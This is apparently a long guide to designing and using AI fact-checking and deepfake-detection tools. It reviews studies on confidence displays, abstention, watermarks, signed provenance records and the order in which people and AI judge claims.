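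In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave bilingual people difficult geography questions and the start of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…". Participants chose between relying on the AI's answer and looking up the answer themselves. They were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English equivalent. The researchers also tested 2024 models. GPT-4o was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin when it used strongly confident language.

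Leaving confidence out also affects how much people rely on an answer. Rathi and colleagues report that people rely on a plain answer even more than on one with an emphatic phrase such as "It's definitely". A tool that omits its confidence figure when confidence is low may therefore make its least certain verdicts look more certain.

### Marking words, steps or the whole answer

A single confidence figure for a whole answer can hide the part that needs checking. In the Port Ellery case, a model might assign high confidence to the claim that spending fell but low confidence to the amount. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, May 2026) tested whether more detailed displays help. In the experiment, 192 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was right on four. All had at least some familiarity with data analysis and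 experience with language models, but none worked in medicine. They could open links in the model's answers or search the web.

One group saw no information about uncertainty. A second saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram in which each supporting or opposing argument had its own score. The fourth saw red shading on individual words to which the model had given a low probability.

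People agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time when they saw uncertainty displayed as shaded words, compared with 67.4% when they saw no uncertainty display. They agreed more often whether the AI was right or wrong. The other two displays had no clear effect on agreement but made people less confident in their own answers. Accuracy was 65.7% without any display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one, but these differences could be due to chance.

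The diagram also discouraged people from checking elsewhere. People who saw it clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Some figures in the paper's text and table disagree, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. That would be a serious drawback in fact-checking, because the arguments and their scores came from the same model whose answer people were supposed to check.

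The reason shaded words increased agreement is less obvious. People may have taken the unshaded words for facts that the system had confirmed. Token probabilities don't justify that inference, since a model may give a word a low probability only because several synonyms would fit. It could split the probability between "council" and "authority" but give a high probability to a wrong percentage that it is copying.

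The three displays in the experiment differed in more than their level of detail. The shading used token probabilities, while the other two used figures the model had generated as text, and each display had a different graphic design. The researchers left the scores uncalibrated to reflect ordinary practice. Better scores might have improved accuracy, but a display that halves the use of links is risky while the scores are poor.

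### Rejecting confident accusations

People may also resist a confident system, especially if it accuses someone of lying. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues tested this with a fictitious AI lie detector in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025). In the study, 373 people each judged ten personal accounts of events such as car accidents or surgery. Half of the accounts contained lies. Participants saw the detector's judgement on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true) and gave their own on the same scale. The researchers told one group that the detector was 54% accurate and the other that it was 89% accurate, and set its answers to match.

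People moved the score an average of 17 points towards "true" when the better detector classed an account as a lie, but only 3 points towards "lie" when it classed one as true. They moved the score further towards "true" when the detector was highly confident that an account was a lie than when it was less confident.

Some of this pattern comes from the scale. A person who ignored the detector and always chose the midpoint would move 45 points from a score of −45 but only 5 from a score of −5. The scale works the same way on the "true" side, however, and people's adjustments there did not clearly grow with confidence. People therefore seem to have been especially resistant to scores that indicated falsehood.

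This resistance hurt people's performance, which the researchers measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen lie receives a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen true account. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. People using the better detector reached 0.76, while the detector alone scored 0.90. With the weak detector, people reached 0.57 and the detector alone 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

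Base rates are one possible explanation. Participants knew that the collection included both true and false accounts, but the instructions did not say that half were false. Someone who assumed that one account in ten was a lie would be right to think that, when an 89% accurate detector labelled an account a lie, the label had only a 47% chance of being correct. Loconte and colleagues similarly propose that people assume honesty by default and worry about accusing someone falsely. People who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies also moved further from its scores.

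The experiment does not show that people would reject a well-calibrated confidence figure, because the researchers assigned the confidence levels at random. The detector was no more accurate when it was "very confident" than when it was "indecisive", and participants got no feedback that could have taught them this. The result is still relevant to a newsroom that uses AI to decide whether a photographer faked a picture. An editor may reasonably demand more evidence before accusing the photographer, and a higher confidence figure alone may not persuade her.

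### Explaining the uncertainty

A figure of 60% shows that a system is unsure but not what would settle the question. The CLUE method, which Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) describe in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, produces a written account of the conflicts in the evidence behind the uncertainty. Given a claim and two or three pieces of evidence, it works in three stages:

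1. It calculates how widely the model spreads its probability over three verdicts: supported, refuted and neutral. The measure, called entropy, is zero if one verdict has all the probability and highest if all three are equally likely.
2. It uses the model's attention weights, which control how strongly the model links different parts of a text, to find pairs of phrases that influenced the verdict. A second model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
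3. The model writes an explanation based on the three most important pairs. In one version of CLUE, the software also adjusts the attention weights to keep the model focused on those phrases.

For the Port Ellery claim, the tool might have a leaflet reporting a 40% cut and the council's accounts showing a 4% cut. CLUE could explain that both documents support a cut but give different figures for its size. A fact-checker would then know to compare the two figures, but she would still have to decide which source deserves more weight.

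Sun and colleagues tested whether the explanations reflected the model's real uncertainty. They inserted extra words into the input and checked whether the explanations mentioned the words that had changed the uncertainty most. For ordinary explanations, the correlation was slightly negative, between −0.03 and −0.13. CLUE raised it to between 0.01 and 0.10, which is still weak. The explanations also covered at most 44% of the phrase pairs selected for them.

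For each of 40 claims, twelve people then ranked three explanations, two from versions of CLUE and one from an ordinary prompt. A CLUE explanation came first 73% of the time for helpfulness and 68% of the time for overall quality. These figures appear to combine the two versions. If so, random ranking would put CLUE first 67% of the time, and the figures are much weaker evidence than they look. However, Sun and colleagues report that each version also ranked above the ordinary explanations.

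In Warren and colleagues' experiment with 208 crowdworkers, uncertainty explanations generated by CLUE did not clearly change reliance. One of the explanations shows a possible reason. It was for the claim that a windmill could never generate the energy spent on building it, and it matched "expended to" in the evidence with "invested in building" in the claim. This match may have affected the model's probabilities, but it gives a reader no information about windmills. One participant called some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused". A developer could filter out such matches and keep only conflicts over facts that a person could look up.

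### When the evidence is insufficient

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* points out that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if low confidence never changes what it does. One useful change is for the tool to abstain from giving a verdict when its confidence is low.

The cut-off should depend on how harmful an error is compared with an unnecessary check. Suppose an organisation considers one published error as bad as ten unnecessary checks. It should then accept a verdict without a further check only if the chance of an error is below one in ten, which means the tool's confidence must be above 90%. This works only if the scores are calibrated. With the invented tool in the calibration table, the organisation would accept all 50 verdicts in the top bin, and ten of them would be wrong. Those ten errors would be as bad as 100 unnecessary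 checks, while checking every verdict in the bin would take only 50.

Conformal prediction is another way to set the cut-off. The system lists every verdict it cannot rule out. The developer uses claims with known answers to ensure that the list includes the right verdict, say, 90% of the time. If the list contains both "true" and "false", the tool abstains. The guarantee again depends on new claims resembling those the developer used.

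Low confidence and insufficient evidence are different problems, however. Suppose Port Ellery's council has not yet published its accounts. A model might still give 85% confidence that the claim is false, because dramatic figures in viral posts are often wrong. That could be a sensible guess, but a fact-checker could not publish it. Even with the complete accounts, which would be sufficient evidence, a model might have low confidence in whether to label the claim false or partly true, because spending did fall.

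A tool should therefore check separately whether it has found a source that could settle the claim. If it hasn't, it should tell the user, even when its confidence is high. CLUE doesn't cover this case because it explains conflicts within the evidence but not what evidence is missing.

The tool can search again before abstaining. Wang and colleagues' system chooses its next step from the two parts of its confidence score. If the model strongly favours one verdict but its explanations contradict each other, the system searches for the disputed point. If the explanations agree but neither verdict has a clear lead, it prompts the model to identify the missing information and searches for that. If both parts of the score are weak, it searches repeatedly. With GPT-4o, the system achieved an F1 score of 0.76 on false claims in one test set, compared with 0.66 for an earlier system that also searched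 in stages.

When both signals are strong, Wang and colleagues' system answers from the model's memory without searching. This saves money, but it leaves a fact-checker with nothing to cite and works poorly for events after the model's training. A verification tool could instead retrieve evidence for every claim and run extra searches for doubtful ones.

If the searches fail, the wording matters because unsure verdicts may have made false headlines more believable in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment. A bare "unsure" leaves readers to guess the reason. It would be more useful to say, "The council has not published last year's accounts. The only source found for the 40% figure is a leaflet that gives no source of its own."

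### Why a calibrated number may not be enough

In an earlier example, a tool was right on 80 claims out of 100, and a fact-checker working alone was right on 12 of the other 20. A calibrated "80%" beside every verdict would not help her find those 12. Scores that varied with the difficulty of the claim would help more, but among verdicts with the same score, she still couldn't tell which ones she should correct.

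People also disagree about what a confidence percentage means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Calibration cannot prevent that mistake, but a short definition beside the figure might, such as "Of 100 past verdicts with this score, 85 were right."

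Even developers use different scales for confidence. In the experiment with 208 crowdworkers, the system's verdict on the windmill claim was "False", with 31% certainty. That certainty was calculated from entropy and was not the probability of being right, but a reader who took it as a probability might reasonably ask why the system didn't choose "true". On one common version of the entropy scale, a model that gives "false" a probability of 81.5% has a certainty of 31%. For the same prediction, the gap between the probabilities of "false" and "true", which Wang and colleagues use in their score, would be 63%.

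Participants in that experiment used the AI's verdict 62.6% of the time when its certainty was above 50% and 46.5% of the time when it was lower, so they clearly paid attention to the figure. But Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong just as often as low-certainty ones, and participants could find this out only by opening the evidence.

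## Detectors for AI-generated images, audio and video

A reader who doubts an AI's verdict on a claim can check the evidence behind it, but a detector that rates a picture "97% AI-generated" usually provides no evidence to check. Users therefore need to know what kind of tool produced the result and what such a result can establish. Three kinds are in common use. Classifiers look for traces that AI leaves in a file. Watermark readers look for a hidden signal that some companies add to their generators' output. Other tools read a signed record of the file's origin that a camera or program has attached to it.

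| | What comes out | What a positive result establishes | What a negative result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A score, often a percentage | The file resembles AI-generated files that the developers used for training | The file does not resemble those files |
| Watermark reader | "Found" or "not found" | A participating company's AI made or edited at least part of the file | The reader found no signal, perhaps because a different generator made the file or cropping removed the signal |
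| Reader of signed records | A list of devices, programs and edits | The signer made these statements, and nobody has changed the file since | Nobody attached a record, or the file has lost it |

Detectors for AI-generated images, audio and video take a file as input and cannot determine whether its caption is true. The *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, distinguishes authentication, which establishes where a file came from, from verification, which establishes whether it shows what people say it shows.

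### Classifiers

Developers train a classifier on genuine and AI-generated files until it can tell the two apart. In a video with a swapped face, for example, it may detect a mismatch between the altered picture and the untouched sound. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) points out that such mismatches come from altering a real recording, so a video generated from scratch by AI doesn't contain them. Classifiers also become less accurate when a fake was made with a method they weren't trained on or when someone has processed the file afterwards. Scores on standard test sets can overstate their accuracy, because some of those sets contain flaws that fakes in circulation lack.

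Detectors can perform much worse under unfamiliar conditions. *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023) compared people with classifiers on genuine and artificial speech, measuring performance by the area under the curve, where guessing gives 0.5. The classifiers achieved a perfect 1.0 under familiar conditions but only 0.25 under unfamiliar ones, because they often classed genuine speech as fake. Human listeners achieved about 0.75 under the unfamiliar conditions. Those classifiers are too old to show how current ones perform, but a user who saw only the scores they displayed could not have told that they had become less accurate.

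False alarms about genuine files can do as much damage as missed fakes. NewsGuard describes a video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café, which social media users shared with a result from Hive, the classifier mentioned earlier. Hive gave a 96.9% probability that AI had generated the video, and some users claimed this proved that Netanyahu had been killed. Other pictures of the same café confirmed that the video was authentic. Someone had apparently applied a filter or light edit that blurred the background, which seems to have triggered the false alarm. Three of the five image detectors that NewsGuard tested were often wrong about real images, according to IDMO's *Audit*, a summary by an Italian media observatory.

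A high score is therefore a reason to investigate a file, but it is weak grounds for publishing an accusation. The score is even weaker evidence where fakes are rare, because false alarms may outnumber correct detections.

### When a tool finds a watermark

Watermarking works differently because it relies on the generator to mark its own images. The generator makes tiny changes that people can't see but a matching program can recognise. Google introduced its SynthID watermark in 2023 and has since marked more than 20 billion items, according to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its own images in May 2026.

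*Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (eWeek, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Snopes found a SynthID watermark in a widely shared picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. People had taken screenshots of the picture and passed them between platforms, but *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (The Next Web) explains that the watermark survived because it is part of the image data. The watermark gave more direct evidence that AI was involved than any classifier score could have.

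A trivial edit with AI can also leave a watermark in a photograph. On 28 November 2026 the American congressman Ro Khanna posted a photograph of himself watching a football game with his father. OpenAI's checking tool found a SynthID watermark in it. Khanna replied the next day that he had used AI to blur some family photos in the room, and posted a second version with those photos blocked out. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) found no watermark in the second version, and Hive rated it unlikely to contain AI-generated content.

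The explanation for the watermark comes from Khanna himself, and the lack of a watermark on the second version doesn't prove that it is an untouched original. The most useful evidence is the two pictures side by side, because anyone can look for differences. An AI editor may also redraw more of a picture than the user asked, so a fact-checker should compare the whole scene. Khanna evidently expected such doubts, since he assured people that a vent in the room "is really like that".

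The watermark reader was apparently right in this case, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that AI had invented the scene. Lead Stories itself wrote that the watermark indicated the image "was created using" OpenAI's tools, when "made or edited" would have been accurate.

That wording doesn't help if the detector is wrong. In October 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the politicians said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation. The politicians could be mistaken, since someone on their staff may have edited a picture without telling them. But a user who saw only the detector's message could not have distinguished these pictures from Khanna's. A newsroom should also record the date of every check, because an update can change the result for the same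 file.

Even when AI editing is certain, a fact-checker has to find out what it changed. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* examines a photograph with garbled writing on signs, shared by John Swinney, the leader of the Scottish National Party. Agency pictures of the same press call showed a very similar scene with clear writing and a darker billboard. The party said that it had edited the billboard because of bright sunlight and that the people were "100% real", but did not say whether it had used AI. Comparing the photograph with the agency pictures established that the event had happened, which was the important question, but not how someone had edited the image.

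### When a tool finds no watermark

Meta launched an image generator, Muse Image, in July 2026, along with a preview of a tool for recognising its pictures. Muse Image adds a watermark called Content Seal, which Meta said would survive cropping. Two Reuters journalists tested this claim on 40 pictures, as Vyas and Davis (2026) report in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*. The tool recognised all 40 originals but missed 22 (55%) after the journalists cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size.

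Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal. The sample of forty pictures was small and the crop was drastic, but people crop pictures for ordinary reasons, and a forger can do it in seconds. If half of the cropped pictures that reach a newsroom came from Muse Image, and the tool never flagged pictures from other sources, a "not found" result would lower the chance that a picture came from Muse Image only from 50% to about 35%, at the rate Reuters found.

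If a file is uncropped, a "not found" result would be strong evidence that Muse Image did not make it, but no evidence against any other generator. SynthID has the same limit because, as eWeek notes, it covers only participating companies. If a SynthID check finds nothing, the picture could still come from a generator that uses Content Seal or adds no watermark.

Chatbots make detection results harder to interpret. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini several times about an image that the White House had posted. Its first answer was that the image contained markers of Google's AI, but its third was that Google's AI had not made the image. Maarten Schenk of Lead Stories had a similar experience with a video, and *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) reports consistent false positives and false negatives under certain conditions.

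A possible cause is that Gemini checks for the watermark and then writes the answer using what Google calls "its own reasoning". The user sees one paragraph and can't tell which part came from the watermark check. A verification tool should show the raw result of that check separately from anything a language model adds. Google opened its SynthID site to the public in October 2026, according to BriefTea's *Real or AI?*, so people no longer have to ask a chatbot.

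### Signed records of origin

The third kind of tool relies on a record attached to the file. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or editing program records how it made or changed the file and whether it used AI, then adds a digital signature. If anyone alters the file or the record afterwards, the signature no longer matches. The Verge Today reports that Google's checking tools now look for C2PA records as well as SynthID, because a file may have only one of the two, or neither.

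A valid record can establish more than the other two methods can. If the original photograph of the flooded station had one, it might give the date and place the picture was taken, which would expose the false caption. But the signature shows only that the signer made the statements in the record. For example, a camera can sign an accurate record for a photograph of an AI-generated picture on a screen.

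A missing record is no reason for suspicion, since a screenshot is a new file that doesn't include the original image's record. It therefore makes sense for OpenAI to use both a signed record and a watermark. The record gives more detail, and the watermark may remain after the record is lost.

### What people do with a detector's prediction

*Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), by Groh and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on how people use a detector. In two online studies, 15,016 participants judged which videos were authentic and which were deepfakes (videos faked with AI). In the second study, 9,492 people first gave their own estimate, then saw the estimate of the leading classifier of the time and could revise theirs.

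*Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports accuracy of 66% for people alone, 65% for the classifier and 73% for people who had seen the classifier's prediction. People and the classifier made different kinds of mistakes, so combining them can improve accuracy. But the classifier's wrong predictions often made people less accurate, so the average gain hides some over-reliance.

People and the classifier together may not have done better than the classifier alone, because the classifier's 65% accuracy was measured on a different set of videos. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier was right on 78% of the 54 videos in the second study, half of which were fake. If that score is comparable with the score of people who saw the classifier's prediction, those people did worse than they would have done by always accepting it.

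The 78% figure also gives a rough estimate of how much correct predictions helped. People's accuracy rose by seven points across all the videos. If wrong predictions lowered it on the other 22%, correct ones must have raised it by more than nine points on average. For example, if wrong predictions lowered accuracy by ten points, correct ones would have raised it by about 12.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data to find which information people had failed to use. Its method measures how much a piece of information would help an ideal decision-maker estimate the chance that a video is fake. The penalty for each estimate is the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 for a fake video and 0 for a genuine one.

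For example, if half of the videos are fake, someone with no other information should always put the chance that a video is fake at 50%, for a penalty of 0.5² = 0.25. Someone who sees the verdicts of a detector that is right 80% of the time should put the chance at 80% when the detector labels a video fake and 20% when it labels it real. The average penalty is then 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, so the detector's information is worth 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

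Guo and colleagues compared such values with the maximum anyone could gain by combining the classifier's predictions, people's answers and seven visible features of each video. The classifier's predictions provided about 65% of that maximum, and people's unaided answers about 15%. The answers people gave after seeing the predictions provided only about 30%, less than half of what the predictions themselves provided.

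Knowing whether a face flickered would have improved people's answers more than the classifier's, which suggests that the classifier was already using this clue and people were not. People seem to have relied more than the classifier did on whether a video showed someone with dark skin, although Guo and colleagues warn that this label was subjective and draw no conclusions about causes. To help people notice flickering, a tool could point to the seconds in which it occurs and let them judge what they see. Modern fakes may not flicker, so developers would have to repeat the analysis for each generation of video.

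Such pointers may be necessary, because a bare warning doesn't teach people to see a fake. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found that people who had read a warning could not spot the irregularities just by looking closer. They had to trust whoever issued the warning, and could dismiss it as biased if they didn't. People who have no suspicion at all are worse off. In the survey reported in *Diverse Misinformation*, participants who had not been told to look for deepfakes were right only 51% of the time. A detector that checks only the videos people upload as suspicious will miss the many that nobody suspects.

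### More reliance for the same quality

Calling a source of advice "AI" can itself make people rely on it more. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do People Rely on ChatGPT More Than Their Peers to Detect Deepfake News?*, tested this using text instead of pictures. At the University of Osaka, 87 students read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated what percentage of each a person had written, with the rest written by GPT-2, a very old language model. The students then saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or another student and could revise their own.

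Fu and Hanaki measured reliance as the share of the distance that a student moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A student who first says 40%, sees advice of 80% and settles on 60% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. On average, students gave a weight of 0.592 to advice from GPT-4 and 0.326 to advice from other students. Yet the two sources were almost equally accurate. GPT-4's advice scored an average of 0.721 and the students' advice 0.719, on a scale where a perfect estimate scores 1 and always answering 50% scores 0.603.

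Heavy reliance helped when the advice was good. GPT-4's better estimates improved the students' answers more than equally good peer advice did, but its poor estimates were less likely to help than poor peer advice. Average accuracy rose only from 0.703 to 0.734 with GPT-4's advice and from 0.713 to 0.727 with peer advice.

Sessions in 2025 added advice from linguists. Students gave it a weight of 0.551, compared with 0.505 for GPT-4's advice that year, although the linguists' estimates averaged only 0.692. The linguists had no financial incentive to be accurate, so this is not a fair test of their ability, but the students did not know that and were responding to the linguists' title. The tasks and models differ greatly from those in a newsroom checking video in 2026. The result is still a good reason to put a detector's measured accuracy next to its name, since users will otherwise guess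 how accurate it is.

### How to word and display the results

CITP recommends that newsrooms use detectors as part of a longer workflow instead of relying on them alone to decide whether something is real or fake. Its guide, which came out of a June 2026 workshop with New York University's journalism school, sorts tools by purpose and type of media. CITP has not tested all of the tools and does not endorse them.

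TrueMedia, a free platform at Georgetown University, has published principles for a single tool. According to TrueMedia's *Tools*, the platform combines several AI detectors, reports their accuracy, uncertainty and known limits, and has a person check every decision that a model makes. These are the organisation's own promises, and they don't show whether users rely on the results appropriately. Together with the 2026 cases, though, they suggest better wording for common results:

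| Common wording | Better wording |
|---|---|
| "AI-generated" (after finding a watermark) | "SynthID watermark found. AI made or edited at least part of this image. This check can't show which part." |
| "No AI detected" (after finding no watermark) | "No SynthID watermark found. Many AI generators don't use SynthID, and editing may remove it." |
| "96.9% likely to be AI-generated" | "Classifier score: 96.9 out of 100. Filters and blurring can cause high scores for genuine videos." |

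A detector's result is better when it names the test and the conditions under which the test fails. Warnings should be few and relevant to the file, because users will stop reading a long list that appears under every result. For example, if an image is small or has unusual proportions, the tool can warn about cropping and leave out the advice about audio.

A tool with several classifiers should also show where they disagree. Suppose three classifiers put the probability that a picture is AI-generated at 97%, 12% and 8%. The average, 39%, looks like mild doubt, but the separate scores show that one classifier responded to something the others did not. It may have detected the output of a new generator, or it may have misclassified a photo because of a filter. Agreement can also mislead, since classifiers trained on similar pictures may all make the same mistake about a blurred background.

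TrueMedia's human check will add little if the reviewer only watches the same video again, since people in Groh and colleagues' experiment were right about two-thirds of the time. The reviewer needs other evidence, such as the evidence people used in the cases above when they compared the café with other pictures of it, found agency photographs of the press call, or got a second version from the person who posted the first. A tool should therefore end its result by recommending a next check that suits the file.

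For the Port Ellery photograph, the result might read:

- Classifiers: two of three found no sign of AI. The third gave a score of 71 out of 100, and it often gives high scores to compressed images like this one.
- Watermark: no SynthID signal found. Other generators may not use it.
- Origin record: none attached, which is normal for a screenshot.
- Not checked: whether the caption gives the right place and date.
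- Next step: search for earlier copies of this image.

The search would lead to the three-year-old news report from another city, and the fact-checker could then reject the caption without deciding which classifier was right.

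## Who judges first, and which cases go to a person

The fact-checker in Port Ellery could read the detector's report before she looks at the photograph, or form her own opinion first. She could also work through the check with the tool step by step, or judge separately from it and have a colleague settle any disagreement. The choice affects what influences her judgement and how long the check takes.

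| Order of work | What can sway the judgement | Human work per claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI first: the person sees the AI's verdict, then decides | The AI's verdict | Least, because she can accept it at a glance |
| Person first: she decides, sees the AI's verdict and may revise | Her own first answer | A full judgement and a second look |
| Step by step: she checks each part of the claim, then compares her answers with the AI's | A mistake or gap in one step | Most |
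| Separately: neither sees the other's verdict, and another person breaks ties | Mistakes that people and the AI share | One full judgement, or two if they disagree |

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI tool's verdict first tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A common remedy is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the tool's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. But people also anchor on their own answers, and may then ignore good advice.

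*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) followed this process stage by stage with 27 people solving visual puzzles with a missing panel. Each person chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change it again. The screen showed the AI's past accuracy, about 76%. People's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, far less than they could have gained by copying it. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, went with 42% lower odds of adopting an AI answer that conflicted with it.

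In a second experiment with similar puzzles, people saw the AI's answer straight away. The AI was right on 60% of these puzzles, and people using it scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, compared with 24.6% for people without it. So people who saw the AI's answer first came close to its accuracy, while those who had already committed to their own answer stayed well below it. The puzzles and participants differed, so comparing the two experiments doesn't properly test the effect of order. But the results fit the usual pattern, in which judging first helps people keep their own correct answers but also leads them to reject some of the AI's correct answers.

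Judging a claim before seeing the tool's verdict is therefore worthwhile for a specialist who is about as accurate as the tool, but not for a reporter who knows little about the subject. It also takes the reporter as long as checking the claim without the tool.

Cohen and colleagues also found that the best kind of help depended on the task. In a third experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who read the AI's explanation scored 72.5%, while those who saw only its answer scored 48.5%. Written explanations had brought no clear gain on the visual puzzles, probably because a paragraph about shapes is hard to compare with a picture, whereas a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the reasoning. Each group had only 20 people, and neither task involved fact-checking. But explanations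 probably also help more with a claim about a budget, where the reader can compare the explanation with the accounts, than with a claim about where someone took a photograph.

### Checking a claim one step at a time

Splitting a claim into parts should make it easier to see where an AI has gone wrong. He and colleagues tested this with 233 crowdworkers, who judged ten claims using Wikipedia documents. GPT-3.5 had split each claim into three facts, and a smaller model had checked them. The AI's overall verdict was right on seven of the ten claims.

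Everyone judged the claim before seeing the AI's verdict. One group made a single judgement and then saw only the verdict. A second group also made a single judgement, but then saw the AI's answer on each of the three facts as well as its verdict. A third group judged each fact separately before seeing the AI's answers, and a fourth did this and also rated how useful each document was. The last two rows of the table are averages calculated from the published results for each claim.

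| | Single judgement | Single judgement, AI's steps shown | Each fact judged | Each fact judged, documents rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 71% | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Agreement with the AI | 80% | 83% | 75% | 72% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 86% | 86% | 80% | 74% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 34% | 24% | 34% | 32% |

He and colleagues conclude that working in steps can help when the AI is misleading. People who judged each fact did better on two of the three claims that the AI got wrong but worse on the third, and their average was the same as that of people who made a single judgement. Where the AI was right, they scored about seven points lower. Three claims are too few to rule out a benefit, but these results show no average gain to offset that loss.

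One example shows how the steps could cause under-reliance. The AI correctly accepted a true claim about the military service of Adrian Haynes, a Wampanoag chief, but the documents did not settle one of the claim's three facts. About 80% of people who made a single judgement accepted the claim, but only 50% of those who judged each fact did. The second group could mark a fact as "uncertain" but had to give a final answer of "true" or "false", so some may have treated missing evidence as evidence against the claim. A professional could avoid this by publishing the unsettled part of the claim as unproven.

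Simply showing the AI's steps had the opposite effect. People agreed with the AI more often. When their initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their answer only 47% of the time, compared with 73% for people who saw just the verdict. An orderly list of steps can evidently persuade people who have not checked them.

Working in steps suited people who could judge each fact accurately. Among those who worked this way, the half who judged the facts more accurately scored 70% overall, and the other half scored 58%. To make people read more carefully, He and colleagues also had them rate the documents, but this increased mental effort and lowered accuracy. A tool could therefore offer the steps for complicated claims without making every user complete them.

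### Guided and open-ended checking

Stepwise checking may work better if the tool also finds good evidence. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) compared using a guided tool to being given a ready verdict and to searching on one's own. Its 961 American participants judged claims about politics, health and international affairs.

In the guided version, people chose whether to look next at the source's record, existing fact-checks, evidence on parts of the claim, or the best arguments on both sides. The tool prompted them for a provisional judgement after each step. A second group received a suggested verdict with its sources, a third searched the web freely, and a fourth read unrelated news.

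| | Accuracy straight afterwards | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ready verdict with sources | 84.0% | 4.43 |
| Guided checking | 83.5% | 4.38 |
| Own search | 73.2% | 4.00 |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 3.80 |

Guided checking was as accurate as the ready verdict but took more steps, about 5.5 per claim compared with 2.6. If speed is all that matters, the ready verdict is better. When people checked new claims without the tool ten days later, those who had done their own searching did best.

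The comparison with people's own searches is less reliable than the others because Churina and colleagues recruited that group later instead of assigning people to all four groups at random. People in that group could also use any tool, so some may have asked a chatbot. Nearly all the claims came from published fact-checks, which the AI could find and repeat, so the ready verdict might have done worse on a claim that nobody had checked. It is also unclear how different the two AI versions were, because the paper first describes the guided version as withholding a verdict but later says that people received one after reviewing the evidence.

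### What people choose for themselves

The 22 people in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* could use automatic checks, a chatbot, tables and charts in any order. Nine usually started with AI, six usually started by hand, and four did both at once. Many changed their approach from one claim to the next. One person started with the automatic check but stopped using it after seeing it make a mistake. Another started by hand and gradually let the automatic check run in the background.

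The participants' final answers suggest that looking at the data again did not always lead them to an independent judgment. The researchers knew the right answers to six claims and could compare 79 verdicts on them. The automatic check, which used GPT-4.1, was right 71% of the time and the participants 76%. On the misleading claims, the figures fell to 41% and 52%. Most of these errors came from one sentence, which said that dramas had the highest average ratings and concluded that audiences everywhere preferred serious stories. The statistic was correct, so a participant could make a chart, confirm the number and overlook the faulty conclusion.

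Most of these people were experienced with data and AI, and no one assigned them an order, so the study cannot show which order was best. But it suggests that a professional tool should let users start where they like and prompt them to check the conclusion as well as the number.

### Separate judgements and a tie-breaker

Berger and colleagues describe a method called the hybrid confirmation tree in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI judge each case separately, so the person cannot anchor on the AI's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case.

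The researchers compared this method with ordinary AI advice using ten existing datasets, which covered tasks such as recognising skin cancer, deepfakes and false headlines. They calculated the method's result for every possible pair of people from judgements already made without AI, rather than testing it on new participants. Separate judgements were more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The gain was 4.6 points for deepfake videos and 3.0 points for headlines, though for headlines the true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of four points to a gain of ten.

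The method's extra accuracy requires more work, because it needed a second person for 42% of the videos and 48% of the headlines. Those people would also have to judge without AI help, which takes far longer for a viral claim than for a short video.

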